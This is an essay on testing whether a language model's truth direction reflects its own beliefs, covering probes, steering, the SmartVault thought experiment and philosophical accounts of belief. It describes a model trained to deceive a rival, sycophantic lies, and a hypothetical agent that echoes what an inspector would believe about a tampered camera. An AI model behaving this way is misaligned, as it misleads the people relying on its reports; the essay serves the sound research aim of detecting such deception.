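# Testing a language model's truth direction by what its reasoning, predictions and actions depend on

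## Truth directions and the usual test by the model's answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that might come next. To compute these probabilities, it produces a long list of numbers for each token at each layer of the network. Researchers call these lists the model's activations. In the transformer design, which most current language models use, each layer adds to the numbers in a token's list, and the running total that passes from the first layer to the last is the residual stream. In Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers per token.

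An activation made up of 8,192 numbers is a point in a space of 8,192 dimensions. To find where true statements lie in that space, researchers can give a model a few hundred sentences like "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", half of them true, and record the activation at each full stop. The activations for true and false sentences often form two clusters with a gap between them. A direction that leads across the gap is a truth direction. It might show what the model treats as true even where its answers are wrong or dishonest, which would be useful when people cannot check those answers.

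Several directions can separate the same true and false sentences equally well. One of them may track only what the model is about to answer, or what a person would believe. Researchers usually choose between them by pushing the activation along a direction and checking whether the model's answer changes. One proposal is to also check whether its multi-step reasoning, its predictions of observations and its actions change.

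### Reading a direction and pushing along it

A linear probe is a small classifier that someone trains on a model's activations from the outside. It multiplies each number in the activation $x$ by a weight, adds everything up, and squeezes the total into a probability:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta \cdot x + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the squeezing function. The weights form a direction in activation space. If the probe works, truth is decodable, meaning that an outside observer can recover it from the activations, but the model may never use it.

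In steering, the experimenter adds a multiple of some direction to the residual stream while the model processes a text, and the later layers continue from the changed activations. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a study of the direction that separates one human language from another, gives the formula $h' = h + \alpha \Delta d$, where $h$ is the activation at one layer, $d$ is the direction, $\Delta$ is the typical distance along $d$ between the two groups it separates, and $\alpha$ is a strength that the experimenter sets. For a truth direction, a flip is a push large enough to move an activation from the false side to the true side, or back.

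A direction that is good for reading truth from a model's activations need not be the best one for pushing them along, as a two-dimensional example shows. The example adds numbers to a case sketched in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). Suppose a model stores truth along the first axis, $+1$ for true and $-1$ for false, and an unrelated feature $f$, such as the topic, along the diagonal $(1, 1)$. Each activation is the sum of the two.

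| Topic $f$ | True statement | False statement |
|---|---|---|
| $-2$ | $(-1, -2)$ | $(-3, -2)$ |
| $0$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |
| $2$ | $(3, 2)$ | $(1, 2)$ |

The simplest way to find a direction from labelled examples is the difference of means, which subtracts the average of the false points from the average of the true points. That gives $(2, 0)$, which is exactly how the model stores truth. But this direction is a poor classifier. It labels the true statement at $(-1, -2)$ as false because the first coordinate is negative.

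Logistic regression, the standard way to train a linear probe, adjusts the weights until the probe separates the labels as well as it can. On these points it settles on $(1, -1)$, which cancels out the topic and scores every true statement $+1$ and every false one $-1$. Adding the difference of means, $(2, 0)$, to any false point gives the true point with the same topic. A push along $(1, -1)$ that changes the probe's score by the same amount moves $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$, which is a true statement whose topic has shifted by one unit. Marks and Tegmark prove that, for bell-shaped clouds of equal spread, correcting the difference of means for that spread gives the logistic-regression direction. Logistic regression therefore finds the direction that best separates the clouds, which can differ from the direction that leads from the centre of one to the centre of the other.

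### Finding a direction without labels

Both methods need someone to label statements as true or false. That is a serious restriction if the aim is to learn from a model what its users don't already know. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed contrast-consistent search, which needs no labels. It relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear-cut question.

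The method starts from contrast pairs, the same question once with "Yes" attached and once with "No". The two versions differ in their last word as well as in their truth, so Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. Then they train a linear probe that gives each version a probability of being true, $p^+$ and $p^-$, and they choose its weights to make the following loss small, averaged over all pairs:

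$$L = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2 + \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2$$

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to one. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would satisfy this term, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence and is small only when one of the two probabilities is near zero. A probe with $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ has a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while a probe that outputs 0.5 for both has a loss of 0.25.

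The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten datasets and five models. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards one answer, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The loss doesn't determine whether a high score means "yes" or "no". Burns and colleagues chose the reading that gave the higher accuracy on the test set, so calling the method "without labels" is slightly generous.

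Burns and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, with a list of wrongly answered questions in front of the prompt. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy in the part of the network that encodes the question went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Taken alone, that suggests a truth direction that doesn't depend on the model's answers. In the part that produces the answer, however, the probe's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, about as much as the model's own. Burns and colleagues also note that prefixes with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the drop in the model's accuracy may come from the strangeness of the prompt and have little to do with imitation of falsehoods.

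### Why several candidates survive

Nothing in the loss is specific to truth. Suppose a text mentions the opinions of a character called Alice. If Alice would agree with "yes", she would disagree with "no", so a probe for her opinion is just as consistent as a probe for truth and can be just as confident. The talk *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* describes a dataset of this sort on which about half of the trained probes tracked Alice's anti-capitalist views instead of the truth.

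Labels don't remove the problem either, because two properties may agree on every labelled example. Jayabahu (2026) calls this perfect aliasing in *The Truth Was Never Gone* and demonstrates it with a small game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model is supposed to report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so a probe fitted on ally conversations could track either.

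In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the prescribed answer differ. Jayabahu used rewards to train Google's Gemma-2-9B until it deceived the rival every time, then scored the probe fitted on ally conversations by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random case of bit 1 above a random case of bit 0. Guessing gives 0.5. At the last layer the probe scored 0.006, which means it ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards. The same probe scores 0.994 when it is read as a probe for the prescribed answer. A probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit with a score of 1.000, but it had about twice as many examples to learn from, and it may only be detecting a copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. Jayabahu does not claim that the model uses the information.

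Even for ordinary facts, there is more than one direction to choose from. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on many kinds of true and false statements, removed its direction from the activations of Llama-3.3-70B, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until they had five directions at right angles to one another, each of which separated true from false with high accuracy on all these kinds of statements. Each is a candidate, meaning a direction that fits the available evidence about truth.

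The clearest example of two candidates that agree wherever anyone can check is a hypothetical case that predates all of these experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a building called the SmartVault, where an AI system guards a diamond by operating many sensors and actuators. The core of the system is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a plan of action, and outputs what the camera will show next. People look at the predicted footage and approve the plans that seem to keep the diamond safe.

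Some plans may be too complicated for anyone to follow. Under one such plan, a thief might take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. To predict that footage correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering internally. So the designers attach a reporter, an extra output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train the reporter on easy scenarios, where people are sure of the right answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in hard ones.

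Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The **direct translator** takes the predictor's own picture of the situation and converts it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every position in space, the direct translator goes through the positions, finds the diamond, and answers accordingly.
- The **human simulator** takes only the footage and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

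In the easy scenarios people are right, so the two reporters give identical answers and training favours neither. If the people who label the data sometimes make mistakes, training will even favour the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only when the camera footage is misleading, in which case the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

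A direction is much simpler than a reporter, which is a whole procedure, but the same ambiguity applies to both. One direction might be a world-model feature, which represents the model's own estimate of how things are and which the model uses to get things right. Another might be a human-simulation feature, which represents what a person with the available evidence would believe. The two features agree on easy statements.

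Burns's companion post *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge …" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022) treats this problem as manageable. Burns expects a future model to represent only a handful of truth-like features, so one to three bits of further information would probably be enough to identify the model's own view. One such bit could come from questions too hard for any person. On those questions, the feature that simulates human answers should give probabilities near 50%, while the model's own estimate should stay confident.

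That seems right for an unsolved problem in physics but wrong for the SmartVault, where a person who watches the doctored footage is confident and mistaken. Both features would then look equally decided, so we need something other than the pattern of confidence to tell them apart. An intervention is the natural thing to try.

### The answer-flipping test

Marks and Tegmark ran what became a standard version of the test on Meta's 2023 LLaMA-2 models. To find where to intervene, they took a prompt that ended with a false statement about Chicago and an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto, for which the statement was true. One token and one layer at a time, they replaced the activation in the Chicago prompt with the one from the Toronto prompt. The model moved towards answering "TRUE" when they did this at the city's name, at the end of the statement, or at the end of the prompt, where the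 model is about to produce its answer. They chose the end of the statement because a summary of the whole sentence seemed to be stored there, some way before the point where the model answers.

For the test itself, the model saw two statements about Spanish vocabulary with the correct labels TRUE or FALSE, then a third statement without a label. Marks and Tegmark added the candidate direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE". They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own reckoning, one step turned an average false statement into an average true one. The result is a normalised indirect effect. For false statements it is

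$$\frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}$$

where $PD^+$ and $PD^-$ are the average probability differences for untouched true and false statements, and $PD^-_*$ is the average for false statements after the push. Zero means that the push did nothing. One means that the model now labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels real truths. With invented figures: if true statements average $+0.8$ and false ones $-0.8$, and the push lifts the false ones to $+0.4$, the effect is $1.2 / 1.6 = 0.75$.

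These are some of the effects on the 13-billion-parameter model. Marks and Tegmark tested all the directions on the Spanish vocabulary, which was not part of the material the directions came from.

| Source of the direction | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Cities and countries | Difference of means | 0.77 | 0.90 |
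| Cities, with negated statements | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Cities, with negated statements | Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Cities, with negated statements | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 |

A direction found from sentences about cities changes how the model labels Spanish words, which is good evidence that it captures something general. The probes classified the Spanish statements about equally well whichever method produced them, but the directions from the plain city statements differed roughly fivefold in their effect on the model's answer. So the test can separate directions that have similar accuracy, at least in this model. Most of the gap disappears in the 70-billion-parameter version, where the directions from cities scored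 0.55 and 0.99 with logistic regression and 0.58 and 0.89 with the difference of means.

The directions in the last two rows come from text with no truth value, in which the final token was either the most probable continuation or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained on this text classified truth badly, and on some datasets did worse than chance. But the difference-of-means version had an effect of 0.70 one way and 0.54 the other. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish data. Even if so, a direction can do well on the test while tracking something other than truth. They also acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they cannot distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed, which is the same problem that the human simulator illustrates.

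Experimenters usually compare the learned direction with a random direction of equal length, as in *Steering the Language Axis*, to rule out that any large change to the model's activations would have had the same effect. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses this control for a correctness direction in Alibaba's Qwen2-7B-Instruct, on 617 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Random directions moved the error rate by only 0.8 percentage points, and directions at right angles to the learned one moved it by 0.3. This is enough to conclude that the learned direction helps produce the output, but not to determine what it represents.

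Results also depend on whether the model has to give a verdict or produce a fact. In the Spanish test it answers TRUE or FALSE, a verdict that one direction can plausibly carry. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), pushing small models towards refusal reliably made them open with the words of a refusal, but pushing them along a correctness direction gave no comparable control over whether they answered correctly. The few answers that changed were mostly to the same handful of borderline questions, and pushing forwards or backwards had much the same effect. The paper's explanation is that a correct answer requires a specific fact, which no single direction can supply.

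### General and specific directions

Ying and colleagues tested several candidate directions from one model in this way. They hypothesized that truth directions range from ones that work for every sort of statement to ones that work for a single domain, and that all of these coexist in the same model. They used statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one of these domains worked well on the others, but failed almost completely (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the data together did well on every type, including sycophantic lies.

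To isolate the specific directions, Ying and colleagues removed the general ones from the activations and trained new probes on each domain alone. These probes did well in their own domain and were near chance in the others. The researchers then intervened on the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, for example two people's names, and measured how much pushing the activations along each direction changed the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities.

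On average, the domain-specific directions raised that difference by 0.05, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. The odds of the right answer against the wrong one therefore rose by about 5% with the former and fell by about 7% with the latter. These effects are small and don't show the model switching answers. They were larger where the model already strongly favoured the right answer, at about $+0.10$ and $-0.11$, and close to zero where it favoured the wrong one. The general direction made both answers more probable, but it raised the wrong one more.

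Still, it is odd that the direction that tracks truth most widely fails to improve the answers. Ying and colleagues offer two explanations. The general direction may mix factual truth with sycophancy, which doesn't help in answering factual questions. Consistent with this, the sycophancy-specific direction hurt the answers more than the general one did. Or the general direction may be a blend that a probe can construct from the specific directions, while only the specific ones influence the output. The model might also rely on the general direction for something other than choosing an answer to a factual question, which the experiment could not detect.

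A consumer of a feature is any later process in the model that reads the feature and whose result depends on it. Every experiment above has a single consumer, the stated answer. In the SmartVault example, training might tie the model's answers to its human-simulation feature. Flipping that feature would then change the reply to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" from "yes" to "no", with a normalised effect near one. Flipping the world-model feature, which tracks the actual diamond, would leave the reply unchanged. The test would therefore strongly favour the wrong candidate. It detects a report-driving feature, one that determines what the model says about a statement, whatever else the model relies on. The answer alone cannot settle whether the model also uses such a feature as a belief.

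## What it means for a model to use a feature as a belief

Suppose someone asks a model how many words a news article contains. The model's activations at each full stop may well separate the article's true sentences from its false ones, so that a probe could decode truth from them, even though the word count doesn't depend on which sentences are true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probing to an old idea in philosophy, that one thing can carry information about another, as smoke does about fire. Smoke carries that information even if nobody sees it, and activations can likewise carry information about truth even if the model doesn't use it.

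A feature affects an output if changing the feature changes the probabilities of what the model writes. This effect can be strong and have nothing to do with belief. For example, suppose a direction only makes the word "FALSE" more likely. Pushing the model's activations along this direction would change its verdicts on statements about Spanish vocabulary, but it would also make the model more likely to bet on a racehorse named FALSE.

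A model uses a feature as a belief if its outputs depend on the feature in the way that the right outputs depend on the facts. For example, when someone going out in the rain asks what to take, the right advice depends on whether umbrellas keep people dry. If the model uses some feature as its belief about umbrellas, then reversing that feature should change the advice, and the new advice should make sense for a world in which umbrellas let the rain through. An effect on outputs is necessary but not sufficient, because many features could affect outputs in other ways.

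### Four criteria for a belief

The umbrella example comes from *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024), which proposes four criteria for calling something inside a language model a belief. The two philosophers start with how we find out what a person believes. When someone chooses between a dollar if it rains tomorrow and a dollar if it snows, the choice shows which they think is more likely. A language model has no use for a dollar, but researchers can read and edit its activations, which nobody can do with a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose to look there. They also noted that models at the time didn't plan over long periods and had few ways to act on the world. Models now carry out long tasks as agents, so their behaviour offers more evidence, but the criteria don't depend on this.

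All four come in degrees:

- *Accuracy*: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, what a probe reads from the feature should mostly be correct.
- *Coherence*: the feature should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should also work for "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
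- *Uniformity*: one way of reading the feature should work for cities, numbers, people and everything else.
- *Use*: the model should rely on the feature, in a role appropriate for belief, when it works out what to write.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does so well. But researchers can only measure accuracy on settled questions, where they know the right answers. They cannot test the model on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", although they would like to ask about claims of this kind. On settled questions, truth also coincides with many other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by scientists.

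Sometimes the property that coincides with truth is much cruder than that. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on sentences without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly". Herrmann and Levinstein later tested such probes on sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". On a set of common facts, accuracy dropped from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about what guessing would give, so the probes weren't detecting truth. Accuracy dropped this far even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

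Coherence can be tested without knowing the answers. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent feature has to mark exactly one of "even" and "odd" as true. But a false picture of the world can also be coherent. If a feature marked as true every sentence that would be true in a world where Napoleon won at Waterloo, its markings would obey all the laws of logic. Contrast-consistent search relies on a version of coherence, which is why it could find a feature that tracks the opinions of a fictional character named Alice.

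Accuracy and coherence together rule out Napoleon's world, because some sentences that people can check come out wrong in it, but they don't rule out a world that differs from ours only where nobody can check. The human simulator in the SmartVault describes such a world, identical to ours except that the diamond is still on its pedestal. Uniformity doesn't help much either, since a careful observer has opinions about every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity mostly as a practical requirement, because researchers would struggle to find a model's beliefs if they were stored in a different place for each topic. That leaves use as the criterion that might separate the model's own view from a well-informed person's.

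### The umbrella and the liar

In the umbrella example, a prompt describes someone who is leaving the house in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella. An experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model uses the feature as a belief, it should now recommend the newspaper, which gives some temporary protection. Recommending the apple would be evidence against this, because doubting that umbrellas work doesn't make an apple more useful in the rain. In a second example, a buyer wants the cheaper of two similar record players, priced at $50 and $75. With "75 is bigger than 50" pushed towards false, the model recommends the $75 one "because it is cheaper".

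These are thought experiments, and it isn't obvious how to run the first one. The prompt never contains the sentence "umbrellas help keep people dry", so there is no full stop to push at. An experimenter could add the sentence, but then the push might only change whether the model treats that particular sentence as true. The model might still recommend an umbrella because of what it learned in training, so unchanged advice would be weak evidence against the feature.

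Herrmann and Levinstein cite Marks and Tegmark's answer-flipping experiment as evidence of use. They admit that nobody has a comprehensive test of use across different subjects and tasks, because nobody understands the overall algorithm that turns a model's beliefs into its output. They compare this to predicting a person. Someone with more true beliefs will generally do better at what she is trying to do, but you can't say what doing better will look like unless you know what she wants.

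A model that lies also does better with true beliefs. Suppose a user asks whether the last train has left, and the model's internal estimate is that it has. An honest model answers "yes", and a lying model answers "no". If an experimenter flips the estimate, the honest model switches to "no" and the lying model to "yes". Both use the feature as a belief, but the same push moves their answers in opposite directions. If the experimenter measures only whether a push towards true makes the model say "true" more often, the lying model's feature will seem to work backwards or not to be a belief at all. The experimenter has to know what the model is trying to achieve to interpret the result.

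### Grammar as an easier case

For grammatical features, the task is usually clear. After "People", a language model will probably continue with "are". If an experimenter edits the activation for "People" from plural to singular, "is" should become more likely, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that this is easy to check.

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding sets out how to test features of this sort. Harding considers a system that performs a specified task, with a measure of how good each output is. The activations at some point in the system represent a property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural, if they carry information about the property, the system uses this information to perform the task, and the activations can be wrong about the property. Harding calls these three criteria information, use and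 misrepresentation, and offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation.

Information is decodability with a number attached. If $Z$ is the property and $h$ the activation, then the information that one carries about the other is

$$I(Z; h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the property beforehand and $H(Z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. A probe's expected loss, measured in the same units, can't be smaller than the remaining uncertainty. If half the nouns are singular, the initial uncertainty is one bit, so a probe with a loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about number.

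To test for use, the experimenter reduces the information about the property, leaves everything else as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding gives an example from a referee. Given "the man with the children", a model puts 99% on "is" and 1% on "are". If the intervention removes the information that the subject is singular, the model should put about 50% on each. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the output may well be worse, but the intervention has disturbed the tense, and the model still treats the subject as singular.

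"Leaves everything else as it was" is a demanding condition. Harding suggests training probes for other properties and checking that their outputs barely change, with a random intervention of the same size as a baseline for how much change to tolerate. No one can check every property, and if two properties always change together, Harding allows that it may be "genuinely indeterminate" which of them the activations represent. Likewise, if every intervention that moves the activations along a truth direction towards "true" also moves them towards "a person would believe this", it might be indeterminate which of the two the model represents.

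An experimenter can test whether a model misrepresents something by correcting the supposed error and checking whether the model improves. Suppose that BERT, an early language model from Google, judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and someone proposes that it has mistaken "waltzes" for a verb. The experimenter moves the activation towards "noun" and changes nothing else. If the explanation is right, BERT should now give a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical. An improvement is stronger evidence than a decline, because far more changes would make the model worse than would correct this particular mistake. Herrmann and Levinstein don't include misrepresentation as a separate criterion, since a feature that assigns truth values can obviously assign the wrong one. But the same test applies to beliefs, because correcting a mistaken belief in the model's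 activations should make the model better at its task.

Harding's approach depends on choosing the task in advance. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that if a feature counts as a representation only relative to one task, the explanations it supports lose much of their generality. That loss seems tolerable for subject-verb agreement, but it is more serious for belief, because part of what makes something a belief is that it can be used for many purposes. A feature that mattered for only one task would look more like a habit. A belief that umbrellas keep people dry, for example, should affect what someone takes on the way out, what they pack for a week in a rainy city, and whether they guess that a pedestrian's coat is wet.

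### Ramsey and the chicken

Identifying beliefs by what they do is a much older idea than language models. In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), a symposium with G. E. Moore, the philosopher Frank Ramsey considers a chicken that refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar after unpleasant experiences with it. One could say that the chicken believes these caterpillars are poisonous. Its refusal is useful if they are, but otherwise the chicken is missing out on food. Ramsey suggests that, for this kind of belief, any action that is useful if and only if $p$ is true might be called a belief that $p$.

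This is the source of Ramsey's success principle, according to which the content of a belief is whatever must be true for actions based on it to succeed. In the SmartVault, sending guards after a thief succeeds only if there is a thief. What someone watching the camera footage would suspect doesn't affect whether the guards catch anyone. If a feature leads the system to send guards, and sending them succeeds exactly when the diamond is gone, then by this principle the feature is a belief about the diamond and not about the viewer.

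Ramsey applied the definition to only some beliefs. He set the chicken example aside to discuss beliefs that people express in words, which he took to consist of words together with a feeling of belief. He thought that these beliefs also matter because of their causes and especially their effects. He asks why anyone would want to feel belief towards true sentences if doing so didn't usually have more satisfactory effects than the alternative.

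The standard objection is that beliefs don't lead to actions on their own. Someone who believes it is raining will take an umbrella if they want to stay dry, and leave it at home if they enjoy the rain. So there seems to be no particular action whose success could determine the belief's content. Ramsey raises this difficulty himself, writing that "there is no uniform action" which a belief always produces, and that it may produce none at all. He replies that a belief's effects are what results from it when certain other conditions are met.

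In practice, an experimenter can write the goal and the available options into the prompt and then predict what flipping the feature should do. This doesn't fully answer the worry about liars, because the model may be pursuing a different goal from the one in the prompt.

### Millikan and the consumers of a representation

Ramsey's account concerns the behavior of the whole chicken. Ruth Millikan applies a similar idea to mechanisms inside an organism. The term "consumer" comes from her work and refers to a mechanism that uses a representation. She holds that a representation's content depends on how its consumers have used it in the past and on the conditions under which those uses normally succeeded.

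Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. One call makes the monkeys run into the trees, which is a good response to a leopard. Another makes them look up, which is a good response to an eagle, and a third makes them look down, which is a good response to a snake. According to Papineau, these responses determine what the calls mean. The monkey that gives the call is its producer, and the monkey that reacts is its consumer.

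Millikan's example of magnetic bacteria, quoted in the blog post *Ruth Millikan's Biosemantics* (2007), shows why consumers matter. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them away from oxygen-rich surface water, which is toxic to them. The magnets respond to the earth's magnetic field, but the bacteria's swimming succeeds only if it takes them to water without oxygen. On Millikan's account, the magnets therefore represent the direction of oxygen-free water. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby and the bacteria swim upwards to their deaths, the representation is false, even though the magnets have aligned correctly with the field.

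In the bacteria's normal surroundings, the direction of the field is also the direction of safe water, so a probe couldn't tell which of the two the magnets represent. Only the purpose of the swimming determines that. Nicholas Shea, another philosopher, argues that a representation must not only have consumers but also carry information about what it represents. This disagreement hardly matters for choosing among truth directions, since all the candidates already carry information about truth.

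A well-known objection to Millikan concerns a creature called Swampman. In Richmond's version, from *What Really Lives in the Swamp*, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to create an exact physical copy of the philosopher Donald Davidson. It seems obvious that this creature would have thoughts, but none of its inner states has a history of successful use, because it has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything. Millikan accepts the consequence, writing in a 1984 passage she quotes in *On Swampkinds* that such a double "would have no ideas, no beliefs, no intentions".

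*Swampman, Etiology, and Content* reports the usual reply, which is that this is an empirical theory of what representations are and not an analysis of the everyday concept. If the theory explains actual minds well, an intuition about a freak accident shouldn't count for much against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) draws a comparison with water, which people can recognise without being experts on what it fundamentally is.

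Unlike Swampman, a trained language model has a history, and several versions of the theory allow learning, as well as evolution, to give something a function. But Harding points out that models go through successive stages of training with different objectives, so it isn't clear which stage determines what a feature is for.

Experimenters also can't measure function in this theory's sense. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a damaged pineal gland still has the function of secreting melatonin, even if it can no longer do so. An intervention on a model shows what a feature does now, but not what training selected it to do. A definition for use in experiments can therefore keep Millikan's focus on consumers, but it must leave out the selection history.

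### Consumers and content-appropriate change

To be usable in a test, a consumer's result has to change when only the feature changes. The result also has to be right or wrong by some standard, such as whether a conclusion follows, a prediction comes true, an action achieves its goal, or an answer complies with the instructions.

Let $c$ be the task and all other information available to the consumer, and let $R(c, t)$ be the result that would be right if the statement had truth value $t$. A flip from true to false produces a content-appropriate change if the consumer's result goes from $R(c, \text{true})$ to $R(c, \text{false})$. If the two are equal, the result should not change. If the new result would be wrong for either truth value, the flip has probably just done damage.

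The table applies this to an invented version of the umbrella example, in which the model has to name either an umbrella or a newspaper. It compares flipping the model's belief that umbrellas keep people dry with only suppressing the word "umbrella".

| What the prompt asks for | Before | After flipping the belief | After suppressing the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The item that gives more protection from rain | Umbrella | Newspaper | Newspaper |
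| Something to read on the train | Newspaper | Newspaper | Newspaper |
| A misleading answer for someone who wants to stay dry | Newspaper | Umbrella | Newspaper |

Unlike the requests for protection from rain and for something to read, the request for a misleading answer can distinguish the two interventions, because the belief and the word then favor different answers. This is the same as the earlier case of the liar, except that the experimenter has asked for the lie and so knows which answer to expect.

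To apply the definition, the experimenter has to decide what would be right if the facts were different, which is harder for some statements than others. If umbrellas let the rain through, a newspaper would be the better choice for staying dry. But it's unclear what advice would be right if 75 were not bigger than 50, because that is impossible. A statement about whether a shop is open today is better to flip, because it could easily have been otherwise and little else would have to change.

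## The argument from getting things right

Whether a crate is empty is as easy to change as whether a shop is open. Suppose a company uses a language model as an agent to manage its warehouse stock. Crate 14 weighs 12 kg empty and 212 kg when full, with 40 pumps of 5 kg each. A worker took out the last pumps this morning, and the model has this information from the picking log. But someone has tampered with the camera, which still shows yesterday's picture of a full crate. An inspector who sees only this picture would believe the crate is full.

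The agent has to tell the inspector whether the crate is full or empty, predict what the scale will read when a forklift puts the crate on it, and decide whether to order more pumps. The scale works, and the agent can place orders without asking anyone.

An honest agent reports its own estimate and says "empty". An echoing agent, trained to say whatever the inspector would believe, says "full". The table shows what should happen when an experimenter flips only one feature. The last two columns are the same for both agents.

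| Flipped feature | Honest agent's report | Echoing agent's report | Predicted weight | Order pumps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Empty" | "Full" | 12 kg | Yes |
| World-model feature | "Full" | "Full" | 212 kg | No |
| Human-simulation feature | "Empty" | "Empty" | 12 kg | Yes |
| Report-driving feature | "Full" | "Empty" | 12 kg | Yes |

In the honest agent, flipping either the world-model feature or the report-driving feature changes the report in the same way, so the experimenter can't use the report to tell the two features apart. In the echoing agent, as in the SmartVault, flipping the world-model feature leaves the report unchanged. In both agents, the predicted weight and the order change only when the experimenter flips the world-model feature.

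### The premises

The argument for using such tasks to choose among candidates has four premises:

1. A model can do some tasks well only if it keeps track of how things are.
2. In those tasks, the model reads an internal variable that carries this information.
3. In those tasks, the model doesn't read a feature that only drives its reports or only carries what a person would believe.
4. Flipping a feature shows whether the model reads it.

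If all of this is right, the candidate whose flip changes the task results in a content-appropriate way is the world-model feature.

The conclusions we draw from a pass and a fail depend on different premises. Suppose that flipping a candidate changes the predicted weight from 12 kg to 212 kg. To conclude that the candidate is the world-model feature, we need premises 3 and 4, which exclude its rivals. If the flip changes nothing, we also need premises 1 and 2 to rule the candidate out, because otherwise the agent might get the weight right without reading any such feature. The argument also doesn't guarantee that the world-model feature is among the candidates, so they might all fail.

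### Tasks that require the facts

An agent can do some tasks well without tracking anything. If the company uses 40 pumps a week, the agent could order 40 every Monday and usually be right. This only means the experimenter should choose tasks carefully. They can change the entry in the picking log and check whether the order changes with it.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that shortcuts alone can't make an agent sufficiently competent at tasks with several steps. Anyone who can set goals for such an agent can work out from its choices how its environment behaves. For example, to find out how often the forklift drops a crate, we can offer the agent two buttons. The agent wins with the left button if the forklift drops at most $k$ of the next 100 crates, and with the right button if it drops more. A competent agent presses the button that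 is more likely to win. If the agent switches from right to left as we raise $k$ to about 10, the forklift probably drops about 10% of crates.

Let $P$ be the true probability that an action has a certain result and $\hat{P}$ the estimate that we get from the agent's choices. Then

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

where $n$ is the number of sub-goals that the agent can pursue in sequence and $\delta$ is how far it may fall short of the best possible success rate. With $P = 0.1$, $n = 101$ and an agent that succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one, the estimate is off by at most about 0.045. The result doesn't extend to short-sighted agents. If an agent is optimal only for goals that it must reach in its very next step, its choices don't determine these probabilities at all.

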